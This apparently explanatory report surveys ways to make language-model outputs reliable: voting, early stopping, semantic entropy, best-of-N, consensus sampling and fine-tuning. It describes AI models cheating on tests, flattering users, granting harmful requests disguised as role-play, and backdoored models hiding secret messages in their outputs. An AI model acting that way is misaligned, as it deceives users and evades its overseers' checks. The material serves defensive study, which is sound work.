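Majority voting is a good way to counter a model's preference for an option's position or letter. Ding shuffled the options of 48 GPQA questions and compared the majority answers under three orders. GPT-4.1 chose the same content under all three for only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini for 35%. Voting on the content of the answer across different orders would spread the effect of such a preference across the options. A model that always picks option B, as Llama 2 13B tended to do on moral dilemmas, would produce a tie when the system swaps two options, which at least shows that it has no steady view.

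The strongest models may have little of this inconsistency to fix. In Ku's tests, GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8% with three very different sets of instructions. Shuffling the answer options made the six strongest models switch between right and wrong answers on at most 6.2% of questions, compared with 25% to 30% for the two small models.

Rewording a question can't correct an error that the model makes under every wording. In Ding's data, participants wrote their own prompts, and on 28% of the GPQA questions, every participant who ran GPT-4.1 got a set of answers that was mostly wrong and had at least 80% agreement. Only two or three people ran each question on average, so other wordings might have worked on some of these questions, but many of the errors probably have nothing to do with phrasing.

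Direct tests of voting over rewordings are older and mostly concern simple tasks. In *DAIL* (2023), a model labels several of its own paraphrases of a text and takes a vote. The model labelled the film review "A well acted and well intentioned snoozer" neutral, but when a paraphrase described the film as quite dull, it correctly chose negative. The method clearly beat ordinary self-consistency on two classification tasks and roughly matched it on a third.

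Other methods reword the question but don't take a vote. *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models* (2023) collects answers to several paraphrases and asks the model to choose among them. It reports accuracy gains of up to 47%. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), the model writes paraphrases and then answers once with all of them in its context. Six of seven models improved on a small set of factual questions. Generating one answer takes less compute than a vote, but there are no other answers to correct it if it is wrong.

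A similar approach might work on disguised harmful requests. If a model refuses a request in plain words but grants it inside a story, restating the request plainly could expose the harm. The model would probably still grant a paraphrase that keeps the story. None of these experiments tested harmful requests.

### What a vote costs, and when to stop

Five samples take roughly five times the computation of one. They can run in parallel, so they needn't take five times as long, but a full vote has to wait for the slowest sample. If one sample in ten is slow, 41% of votes of five will include at least one slow sample. Users also can't read the answer as the model writes it, because the winning answer isn't known yet.

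The simplest way to save computation without changing the result is to draw samples one at a time and stop once the vote is decided. In a vote of five, the system can stop when three samples agree, because the other two can't overturn them. Model A would then need 3.03 samples on average instead of five. This takes longer than running the samples together, though, so a developer has to choose between saving computation and saving time.

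Other rules stop before the result is certain. *Escape Sky-high Cost* (2024) draws samples in small batches and stops when all the answers in a batch agree. If no batch agrees before a fixed limit is reached, it takes a vote over all the samples. With batches of five, model A would stop after the first batch 95% of the time, and a model that splits 70 to 30 between two answers would do so 17% of the time.

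*Let's Sample Step by Step* (2023) gives a rule for when to stop sampling. After each sample, the rule estimates the probability that the leading answer is the model's most common one, and sampling stops when this passes a threshold. The estimate compares the leading answer, which has *v*₁ votes, with the runner-up, which has *v*₂. If every split between them was equally likely beforehand, the probability comes from a Beta distribution with parameters *v*₁ + 1 and *v*₂ + 1. Four votes to none gives 97%, enough to stop at a threshold of 95%. If the runner-up has one vote, the leading answer needs six votes in total. In tests on several models and tasks, the rule used significantly fewer samples with no significant change in accuracy.

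How many samples early stopping saves depends on how often the model gives the same answer. In Ding's simulation on the stored samples, stopping at consensus took 19.8 samples on average instead of 50, with the same error rate. When GPT-4.1 mini wrote out its reasoning first, it took 82% fewer samples. Bahuguna's rule was to draw eight samples, stop if at least three-quarters agreed, and otherwise draw the full 64. This used 37% fewer samples for Qwen and 29% fewer for Llama, and accuracy fell by less than 0.2 percentage points.

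Stopping a vote early can be as accurate as taking every sample even when that accuracy is poor. In Ding's simulation, the majority was wrong on 60.3% of questions with or without early stopping. Some newer stopping rules come with a statistical guarantee, but it only covers whether the leading answer is the model's most common one. On a question the model usually gets wrong, such a rule therefore stops on a wrong answer.

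Agreement between samples can be a better reason to stop sampling if the samples are produced in different ways. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) has the model solve a problem once in words and once by writing a program, and can stop after two samples if the answers agree. An arithmetic mistake in the worded solution is unlikely to recur in a program that does the calculation. But if the model misreads the question, both solutions may contain the same mistake.

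## Can a vote be taken on open-ended answers, across models or on actions?

Free text rarely repeats word for word, unlike numbers and multiple-choice letters, so a system can't take a vote just by counting identical answers. If an answer has 20 places where either of two wordings would do, a model can write it in more than a million ways without changing its meaning. Five samples would probably be five different texts with one vote each.

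### Grouping answers by meaning

One solution is to count meanings instead of texts. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, drew ten answers to each question and put two answers in the same group if each *entails* the other, meaning that if one is true, the other must be too. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" form one group. A language model judges whether one answer entails another. According to *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), the program takes the answers one at a time, compares each with a member of each existing group, and starts a new group if none matches.

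A system could then return an answer from the largest group, which would be a majority vote on meaning. Farquhar and colleagues instead used the groups for *abstention*, which means returning no answer when the samples disagree too much. They measured disagreement by the *semantic entropy*, which in its simplest version is

*H* = −Σ P(*C*) log₂ P(*C*)

where P(*C*) is the share of the answers in group *C*. If all ten answers mean the same thing, *H* is 0. If they split eight to two, it is 0.72, and if all ten differ, it is 3.3. The system declines to answer when *H* is above a chosen threshold.

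Farquhar and colleagues tested this on 30 combinations of tasks and models. When a wrong answer was paired with a right one, the wrong one had the higher semantic entropy about 79% of the time. For entropy calculated without grouping, the figure was 69%. The models they tested, such as Llama 2, are now old.

A system that abstains when its samples disagree gives fewer wrong answers but leaves some questions unanswered. For example, if a model gets a yes-or-no question right on 80% of runs, a majority vote over five samples is wrong 5.8% of the time. If the system answers only when at least four samples agree, it is wrong 0.7% of the time but gives no answer 26% of the time.

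Farquhar and colleagues designed their method only for random failures. When they asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes a similar wrong one. If the model had learned a misconception in training, it would give the same wrong answer every time. The entropy of its answers would be zero, so the system would never abstain.

Grouping can also go wrong. Asked when a television service launched, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the program put the answers in separate groups and treated the model as uncertain.

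Longer answers are harder still, because two of them may agree on some claims but not others. The researchers split each biography written by GPT-4 into separate claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question. A biography had about seven claims, so checking one took at least 20 extra answers.

### Asking a model to pick the most typical answer

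In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) drew eight samples from a model, put them in one prompt and asked the model to choose the one most consistent with the rest. This can work even when no two answers match. For a question whose answer was a list of names, the model chose the list whose names appeared most often in the others.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the method gave more truthful answers than sampling one answer at temperature 0. The share rose from 62.1% to 67.7% for Google's PaLM 2-L and from 79.8% to 82.5% for GPT-3.5. On the GSM8K maths problems, PaLM 2-L scored 90.2% with the method and 90.4% with an ordinary vote.

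Programs allow a more direct comparison, because a system can run them and group those that produce the same output. On a test of database queries, voting this way scored 45.6%, and asking the model to choose an answer scored 45.5%. The model's choice is therefore a reasonable substitute when running the code would be slow or unsafe.

Accuracy on GSM8K fell with 16 samples instead of eight. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues suggest this may be because models handle long prompts less well and count imperfectly. How a model chooses can also vary with the task. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025) describes a model that checked maths answers step by step before choosing one, but chose between programs without checking them first.

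*Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (Oh and Lee, 2025) measured how often the chosen answer belonged to the majority. With ten samples per question, Llama 3.1 8B chose a majority answer 79.1% of the time on average over seven tests, slightly better than the 74.9% expected from a random pick. The larger Llama 3.3 70B did so 90.1% of the time, compared with 86.2% for a random pick.

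Their own method adds six specially trained tokens to the end of each answer. The model uses these tokens to compute a list of numbers that represents the answer's meaning, and the system picks the answer whose numbers are most similar to those of the others. This method found a majority answer 93.0% of the time with Llama 3.1 8B. It added less than 1% to the running time, while asking the model to choose added 7% to 18%.

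Finding the majority answer more reliably did little to improve truthfulness. On TruthfulQA with the small Llama model, Oh and Lee's basic method found a majority answer 93% of the time, compared with 81% when the model chose. But 43.5% of the method's answers were truthful, compared with 44.2% when the model chose and 39.9% for a single sample, probably because the majority answer was often wrong. Asking a model to choose can even lower quality. On a set of programming problems, it reduced Llama 3.3 70B's success rate from 82.3% to 79.9%.

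### Choosing the best of several answers

In *best-of-N* sampling, a system draws *N* answers, has a scoring model rate each one and returns the highest-rated. The answers don't have to match, and the system can return a good answer even if it is rare. If a model solves a problem on 10% of runs, 20 samples have an 88% chance of including a correct solution. A perfect scorer would find it, while a vote would probably choose a common mistake.

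Real scorers make mistakes, and drawing more answers raises the chance of including one that the scorer overrates. For example, 60% of a model's answers might be good and score 8, 39% might be plainly bad and score 3, and 1% might be bad but look excellent and score 10.

| Answers drawn | Good answer returned | Overrated bad answer returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1% |
| 5 | 94% | 5% |
| 20 | 82% | 18% |
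| 100 | 37% | 63% |

Choosing among five answers removes most of the failures, but with 100 the system usually returns the kind of bad answer that the scorer overrates. The scorer's systematic error has turned a rare, random failure of the model into a common one. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that accuracy on GSM8K also rises and then falls as N increases in ordinary best-of-N.

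A common explanation is that scorers misjudge answers unlike those in their training data. Some researchers therefore try to improve the scorer, and others favour more familiar answers. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that several scorers can also be combined, and that these methods have had mixed success. A developer can at least plot accuracy against *N* on questions with known answers and keep *N* below the point where accuracy starts to fall.

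A scorer that shares the model's misconceptions will also mark its mistakes as correct. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. One judge, Qwen2.5 72B, rated 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model was more accurate, at 51% against 41%. Every judge gave higher ratings to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy.

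### Do different models make the same mistakes?

If a model fails on a prompt every time, drawing more samples from it won't correct the failure, but a vote that includes other models might. Suppose each of three models always fails on 1% of prompts. If the prompts on which each model fails are unrelated, two or more models fail together on only about 3 prompts in 10,000, so a majority vote removes about 97% of the failures a single model would make. The vote removes none of them if all three models fail on the same prompts.

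Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared many models in pairs on thousands of multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. They counted how often both models in a pair chose the same wrong option when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
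| Helm (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between them.

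These figures somewhat overstate the problem for voting. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would agree more often than they would by guessing at random. If the official answer to a question is wrong, accurate models will agree with each other and be marked wrong. The figures also don't measure how often two models fail on the same question, which matters just as much for a vote.

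Goel and colleagues used a measure similar to Cohen's kappa to find how much more two models agree than unrelated models of the same accuracy would. They compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers and found that similarity rose with ability. They warn that this could make panels of AI judges less independent. Both studies used multiple-choice questions and models from early 2025 or before, so the overlap between today's best models on harmful requests or long answers could be higher or lower.

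A developer can measure how often candidate models fail together by running them on the same prompts. A weaker model may add more to a vote than a stronger one if its failures overlap less with those of the other models.

### Consensus sampling

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes combining models using the probability that each gives to a whole text, which is the product of its token probabilities. The answers don't have to be matched, grouped or scored. The paper is mainly concerned with harm that nobody can see in the text, such as a hidden security flaw or a secret message. A filter can't block harm it doesn't recognise, but a text that only one of several models would write is suspicious whatever it contains.

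The developer chooses *k* models, a number *s* of them to rely on as safe, and a maximum number of rounds *R*. The developer doesn't need to know which models are the safe ones. For a given prompt, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick one of the *k* models at random and draw an answer *y* from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the *k* models would give *y*, and sort these probabilities from smallest to largest.
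3. Return *y* with a probability equal to the mean of the *s* smallest values divided by the mean of all *k*.
4. If the algorithm rejects *y*, start another round.
5. After *R* rejections, abstain.

The chance that a round draws *y* is the mean of all *k* probabilities. Multiplying this by the acceptance probability in step 3 leaves the mean of the *s* smallest probabilities as the chance that the round returns *y*. That can't be more than the mean over any *s* models, including the safest. Adding up over all unsafe answers and all rounds gives the guarantee:

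chance of an unsafe answer ≤ *R* × (mean risk of the *s* safest models)

where a model's risk is its own chance of giving an unsafe answer to the prompt. The bound holds for any definition of unsafe, because the algorithm never uses one.

To find how often the algorithm abstains, add up the mean of the *s* smallest probabilities over every possible answer and call the total *Z*. This is the chance that a round returns something, so

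chance of abstaining = (1 − *Z*)^*R*

This example uses three models (*k* = 3), two of them safe (*s* = 2), and five rounds (*R* = 5). It allows only two possible answers, one safe and one unsafe, to keep the arithmetic short.

| | Unsafe answer | Safe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Model 2 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Model 3 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Chance that a round draws it (mean of all three) | 0.307 | 0.693 |
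| Chance that a round returns it (mean of the two smallest) | 0.010 | 0.545 |
| Chance of acceptance once drawn | 3.3% | 78.6% |

Picking a model at random would give the unsafe answer about 31% of the time. With the algorithm, *Z* is 0.010 + 0.545 = 0.555, so the probability of abstaining after five rounds is 0.445⁵, or about 1.7%. When the algorithm answers, the answer is unsafe with probability 0.010 ÷ 0.555, so it gives the unsafe answer about 1.8% of the time overall. The guaranteed upper limit is 5 × 0.01 = 5%. With only one round, the algorithm would give the unsafe answer 1.0% of the time but abstain 44.5% of the time.

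An ordinary vote with one sample from each model would do just as well here. It would give the unsafe answer 1.8% of the time and never abstain. Consensus sampling is meant for longer outputs, where samples almost never match. It needs only one sample, provided the other models might also have generated it.

That condition is also its main weakness. To calculate the *overlap* between safe models, Kalai and colleagues take the lowest probability that any of the models gives each possible answer, then add these probabilities together. The overlap ranges from 0, for models that never write the same text, to 1, for identical models.

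Small differences in style can make the overlap tiny. For example, two safe models might differ only in wording, so that wherever there is a choice between two phrases, one picks the first 90% of the time and the other picks the second 90% of the time. If the third model only writes texts that neither of them would, *Z* is half the overlap.

| Wording choices in the answer | Overlap of the safe models | Abstains after five rounds |
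|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 59% |
| 3 | 0.056 | 87% |
| 5 | 0.017 | 96% |

A page of text contains far more than five such choices. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which even models trained by the same method had little overlap. They suggest the problem may be smaller than this arithmetic implies, because a model often continues in the style of the text so far. They also suggest having large models write short hints for a small, trusted model, which would then write the answer. Another option is to accept answers more readily, but this weakens the guarantee by the same factor.

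The risk bound holds for any *s*, as long as at least *s* of the models are safe. The guarantee against constant abstention also requires the safe models to be a majority and to overlap. Neither guarantee helps if most of the models fail in the same way. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect the method to work better against a backdoor planted in one model than against jailbreaks, which often work on many models at once.

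The guarantee also applies to one prompt at a time. With five rounds, a hostile model can leak at most log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, of a secret in each answer. A 20-digit card number contains about 67 bits, so leaking it would take at least 26 answers.

Kalai and colleagues tested the algorithm on synthetic distributions and on images, but not on text. In the synthetic test, three sources produced strings of 64 zeros and ones, and one source's strings contained a hidden message. The algorithm suppressed longer messages more strongly, and it abstained less often with more rounds.

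In the image test, the model Janus-Pro-7B drew pictures for 30 prompts. One of the three sources hid a fictitious card number in every picture. The algorithm never returned such a picture, and as the number of rounds rose from one to four, abstentions fell from 37% to none. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe pictures could still be as high as 12%. The two safe sources were also the same model, so they overlapped completely. The test therefore shows that the mechanism works, but it doesn't cover the hardest case, in which the safe sources overlap only partly.

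### A version that always answers

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (December 2025) proposes *Reliable Consensus Sampling*, which never abstains. It keeps every rejected answer and, after *R* rejections, takes the few with the highest acceptance probabilities. It scores each of these by adding up the probabilities that the models gave it, leaving out the *s* smallest, and returns the answer with the highest total.

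This last step adds a term to the risk bound, (1 − *Z*)^*R* times the chance that the step picks an unsafe answer. In the worked example above, the step runs 1.7% of the time and picks the unsafe answer only if all five rejected answers were unsafe, so the total risk rises slightly, from about 1.8% to 2.0%. But when safe models barely overlap, the last step runs almost every time and the bound guarantees very little.

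In the paper's tests with unsafe models in the minority, the original algorithm had a "safe rate" of 20% and abstained 72% of the time, while the new one had a safe rate of 83%. The safe rate exaggerates this gap because it counts every abstention as a failure. About 72% of the answers the original did return were safe by this measure. When the unsafe models worked together, though, the original's safe rate fell to 1.5%, while the new one's was 68%.

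The measure is doubtful because it counts an answer as safe if it came from a safe model, whatever the answer contained. An unsafe model can produce a harmless answer, and consensus sampling is supposed to accept that answer if the safe models would have given it too. The unsafe models were also simulated by altering the probabilities of ordinary models. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often users would see a harmful answer.

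### Why agents often can't vote on what they do

Voting works on answers because the system can discard the ones that lose. An agent can't take back an action such as sending an email, making a payment or deleting a database. If five copies of an agent each issued a customer's refund and then voted, the customer might already have received five refunds.

Even when actions have no lasting effects, the copies soon face different decisions. If one copy renames a file and another deletes it, their next steps start from different situations, so a vote between them makes no sense. Kalai and colleagues leave the use of consensus sampling in agents to future work.

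An agent can instead vote before it acts, by drawing several proposals for the next step and carrying out only the winner. The proposals are easiest to compare as structured commands, such as a payment with a recipient and an amount. If an agent makes an independent, fatal mistake on 1% of steps, a task of 50 steps fails about 39% of the time. With a vote of three on every step, it fails about 1.5% of the time, for roughly three times the computation. This works only if the mistakes are random. The votes may also split simply because several different steps are equally good.

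Asking a yes-or-no question, such as "Should the agent carry out this exact command now?", avoids splitting the vote over wording. Kalai and colleagues note that overlap on such questions is just agreement, so separately developed models can vote too. The question has to include every detail of the action, because models that agree to give a refund may disagree about the amount.

For actions that can't be undone, a system can require a unanimous yes vote and otherwise ask a person. Suppose a model wrongly approves a harmful deletion on 10% of runs. A majority vote of five would approve it 0.9% of the time, and a unanimous vote about once in 100,000. But requiring unanimity also delays legitimate deletions. If the model approves a legitimate deletion on 95% of runs, a unanimous vote of five sends 23% of them to a person. Unanimity also doesn't help if the model approves the harmful deletion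 on every run.

Some tasks allow a vote on finished work. Agents that repair software can each work in a separate copy of the code, and the system can then test the results and apply only one. This isn't possible when the task involves other people or live systems, but an agent can draft an email or prepare a payment and wait for the vote before sending it.

Voting on one step at a time can miss harm that comes from several steps together. Copying a customer list to a shared folder and making that folder public a few minutes later may each look reasonable, but together they expose the list. The voters therefore need the whole plan and a record of what the agent has already done, as well as the next command.

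## Can fine-tuning repair the prompts on which a model fails?

Filters and votes don't change the model, so a prompt that produces a bad answer on every run will keep doing so, and the system has to run the extra checks or generate the extra samples each time. Fine-tuning changes the probabilities from which the model draws its answers, so it could cut a prompt's failure rate from 95% to 1%. But the developer has to find the failure first, and the repair also has to work on similar prompts that the developer didn't collect.

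### The repair procedure

A repair usually takes four steps:

1. Collect prompts on which the model fails, running each one several times.
2. Write or select a better answer to each prompt.
3. Train the model on these prompts and answers.
4. Retest it on new prompts of the same kind, and on harmless prompts that resemble them.

The second step is easier for random failures. If the model fails on a prompt in half its runs, the developer can sample a few answers and keep a good one. If it fails in every run, the better answer has to come from a person, another model, or the same model given a different prompt.

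In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) took the last of these routes at Google DeepMind. They disguised harmful requests from HarmBench in several ways, for example as role-play or as one item in a long list of harmless requests. For each model, they kept the cases where it refused the plain request but granted the disguised one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples. They used the model's own refusals of the plain requests as the better answers. They then retested the models on different harmful requests, with some disguises from the training data and some new ones.

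Retesting the fine-tuned model on its training prompts would show only that it had learned those prompts. If it failed on none of 300 new prompts, the rule of three would put its average failure rate on such prompts below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, describe an AI agent that carries out such repairs with little human help. They report fewer failures on sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak.

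### Learning from good answers or from pairs

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the example answers. Its loss, the number that training is designed to reduce, is −log π(*y*|*x*) for each example, where π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model gives to answer *y* after prompt *x*. If the model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 10%, that token adds 2.3 to the loss, compared with 0.1 at a probability of 90%.

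In *preference training*, each example has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, give an example meant to reduce sycophancy. A model answers a question, and the user replies, "Are you sure?" and suggests a different answer. In the better answer the model keeps to its view, and in the worse one it gives in.

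Older methods use such pairs to train a separate reward model, then use reinforcement learning to raise the reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, known as DPO, that trains on the pairs directly. Its loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(β log[π(*y*⁺|*x*) ÷ π₀(*y*⁺|*x*)] − β log[π(*y*⁻|*x*) ÷ π₀(*y*⁻|*x*)])

where *y*⁺ is the better answer, *y*⁻ the worse one, π₀ a frozen copy of the model from before training, and σ the same function that turns a probe's total into a probability. In words, the loss falls as the better answer gains probability, relative to the original model, compared with the worse one. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the frozen copy also limits how far the model drifts. The constant β sets the strength of that limit and is 0.1 in the sycophancy example.

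Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If the better answer becomes ten times as likely and the worse one a thousandth as likely, the loss falls to 0.34. Halving the probability of each of ten tokens in an answer is enough to make the whole answer about a thousand times less likely.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so it can fall even when the better answer becomes less likely. If the better answer becomes half as likely and the worse one a hundredth as likely, the loss falls to 0.52. The lost probability goes to other answers, which may also be bad. One human researcher who took part in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's study avoided preference training for this reason, citing an experiment in which the training cut Llama 3 8B's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%.

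### Consistency training

A model often answers a plain question well but answers worse when the user adds an opinion or disguises the question. *Consistency training* teaches the model to treat the altered prompt like the plain one. Irpan and colleagues compared two versions of this training.

The output-based version, *bias-augmented consistency training*, is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers. The model first answers a plain question, such as "What is 2 + 2?". The developer then adds a cue, such as the user saying they like a wrong option, and trains the model to respond to the altered prompt with its original answer.

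Fine-tuning a model on its own current answers avoids teaching it outdated ones. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was trained on sycophancy examples with answers from the much older GPT-3.5, its MMLU score fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. When it was trained on its own answers instead, it scored 89.1%. The benefit was less clear for jailbreaks, where the older answers came from the previous generation of Google's models and sometimes worked better than fresh ones.

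The activation-based version, *activation consistency training*, doesn't train on answers at all. The idea came from an experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. While the model read an altered prompt, the researchers replaced its activations with those it had produced for the plain prompt. The model then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Replacing the activations in a single layer gave only 65%. Training can teach the model to produce similar activations by itself, using the loss

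loss = average of ‖**h**(altered prompt) − **h**₀(plain prompt)‖²

where **h** is the list of activations at one layer and one token, and **h**₀ is the original model's list for the plain prompt. The double bars and the square mean the sum of the squared differences. The average covers every layer but only the tokens at the end that the two prompts share, because training on all tokens made the model unstable.

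The next table gives the share of questions on which each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion. In the preference-training column, each model was trained to prefer its answer to the plain prompt over its answer to the altered prompt.

| Model | Before training | Output-based | Activation-based | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 72.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 71.9% |
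| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 73.0% |

Both kinds of consistency training helped every model, and MMLU scores changed by no more than 2.5 percentage points. Gemini improved least, perhaps because it had the least room to improve. Preference training worked best on the smallest model but made Gemini more sycophantic.

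The two versions differed more on jailbreaks. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on two sets of disguised harmful requests (ClearHarm and WildguardTest) and two sets of harmless requests that look harmful (XSTest and WildJailbreak).

| Training | ClearHarm attacks that succeed | WildguardTest attacks that succeed | XSTest requests answered | WildJailbreak requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
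| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Output-based | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Activation-based | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Preference training | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| Older model's answers | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

Output-based training stopped nearly all the ClearHarm attacks, but the model then refused about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. Those requests are written to look suspicious, so ordinary users would probably see far fewer refusals. The two sets of harmless requests are also small, at 86 and 105. Irpan and colleagues chose the training settings that best balanced safety and helpfulness on other data, and some milder settings reduced helpfulness less. They expect that adding harmless requests with proper answers to the training data would reduce the refusals, but they didn't test this.

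Even at a success rate of 2.9%, an attacker who tries many disguises may still succeed. The repair was weaker on Gemma 3 4B, where the success rate of ClearHarm attacks fell from 88.8% to 33.7%.

### When the plain answer is also bad

Consistency training spreads whatever the model does on plain prompts to altered versions of those prompts. Irpan and colleagues therefore used only jailbreak examples in which the model had refused the plain request. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute tested what happens when the model already behaves badly. They trained open models to misbehave, then applied seven kinds of consistency training.

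Some of these models had learned to cheat on tasks, for example by writing a program that gives the expected test results without solving the problem. Activation-based training cut cheating by 55 percentage points on average, and output-based training cut it by 49. Other models had learned to confirm users' wrong answers to arithmetic questions. Activation-based training increased this sycophancy by 19 points on average. Output-based training increased it by 10 points, but results varied so much between the 20 runs that the increase could be due to chance.

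Africa and Mani attribute this difference to cheating taking many forms, while sycophantic answers followed one pattern of validation and praise. Training for consistency would then weaken the erratic behaviour and strengthen the stable one, much as a majority vote removes random failures and keeps systematic ones. But in one of their controls, training a model on a single answer of its own per prompt, without comparing or choosing among answers, also reduced cheating somewhat and did not increase sycophancy. Some of the reduction in cheating may therefore come from retraining on the model's own text rather than from consistency.

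The effect also depends on the model's earlier training. The five methods that generate new training answers raised sycophancy by about 20 points in Llama 3.1 models that had only been pretrained, but hardly changed it in the versions that Meta had already fine-tuned as assistants. Africa and Mani advise developers to fix stable faults such as sycophancy before consistency training, and to test the model again afterwards.

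### Training the majority answer into the model

A developer can also *distil* a majority vote, which means training the model to give, in one sample, the answer that the vote would have chosen. *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) does this with preference pairs. The model answers new problems many times, and training then favours answers that many samples share over answers that few share. The process repeats with the improved model. This training doesn't require the correct answers, but on school maths problems it worked nearly as well as training that does. On a set of logic puzzles, Llama 3 8B trained this way did better than the much larger Llama 3 70B.

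Later methods use reinforcement learning. They give each sample a reward of 1 if it matches the majority answer and 0 otherwise, update the model and vote again. This makes the model more reliable when the majority is right, but entrenches the mistake when it is wrong. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer on 60% of runs and the right one on 40%, and each round of training doubles the odds of the majority answer. The wrong answer's share rises to 75%, then 86%, then 92%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the model's most likely answer drives its probability towards 100%, whether or not it is correct.

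Training of this kind, carried far enough, has the same effect as a vote with unlimited samples, which was less accurate than a single answer in the earlier example of easy and hard questions. It is also harder to reverse than a vote, because the developer needs an older copy of the model instead of just drawing fewer samples. Training also removes a warning sign, since the 60–40 split that could have made the system abstain is replaced by samples that nearly all agree.

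*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained on its own majority answers to AIME25, a set of competition maths problems, almost all of which it got wrong. Agreement between its samples approached 100% while its accuracy fell to zero. Few developers would train such a small model on such hard problems without correct answers, but *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the majority answer is wrong much more often as questions get harder.

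One safeguard is to take the votes from a fixed copy of the model instead of the one in training. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), this made training much more stable and gave similar accuracy. Mistakes the model picks up during training no longer affect later votes, but it still learns any wrong answers chosen by the fixed copy's votes.

Another is to reward the majority answer only when agreement is strong, as *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes. A common training method scales the reward for each majority sample by

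√((1 − *f*) ÷ *f*)

where *f* is the majority answer's share of the samples. With a share of 80% the result is 0.5, but with 10% it is 3, so each sample in a weak majority has six times the influence. Skipping weak majorities avoids this. It doesn't catch confident mistakes, though, and in Ding's data GPT-4.1's strongest majorities on hard science questions were wrong about half the time.

A more promising safeguard is to use information from outside the model. For example, one can run a program to check a calculation, then give verified answers more weight in the vote. Without such a check, consensus offers "no independent guarantee of correctness" (*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, 2026).

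*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that majority votes can sometimes replace verified answers in training, even when some of the votes are wrong, depending on whether the errors across a whole batch of questions have something in common. Unrelated errors may largely cancel out, while a shared misconception would push the model in the same direction each time. This may explain why the method often improves average accuracy, but a higher average doesn't guarantee that the particular prompt a developer needs will work.

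### When is training cheaper than voting?

A vote costs extra on every query, while training is mostly a one-off cost. Suppose each call to a model costs $0.01. A vote over ten samples adds nine calls, or $0.09 per query. If a $50,000 fine-tune makes a single answer as good as the vote, it pays for itself after

$50,000 ÷ $0.09 ≈ 556,000 queries

The result depends heavily on the price of a call and on how many samples the vote really needs.

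| Vote that training replaces | Extra cost per query | Queries to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Ten samples at $0.01 | $0.09 | 556,000 |
| Ten at most, but four on average with early stopping | $0.03 | 1.67 million |
| Three samples at $0.01 | $0.02 | 2.5 million |
| Ten samples at $0.001 | $0.009 | 5.56 million |

The model also has to handle 556,000 queries before the developer replaces it, which means about 3,100 a day if a new model arrives after six months.

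Any difference in accuracy changes this calculation. Suppose the trained model gets one more query in a hundred wrong than the vote did, and each wrong answer costs $1. The saving falls to $0.08 per query, and the break-even point rises to 625,000 queries. If each wrong answer costs $9, the saving disappears. The comparison doesn't apply to prompts that always fail, because a vote wouldn't fix them.

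### Ten targeted repairs

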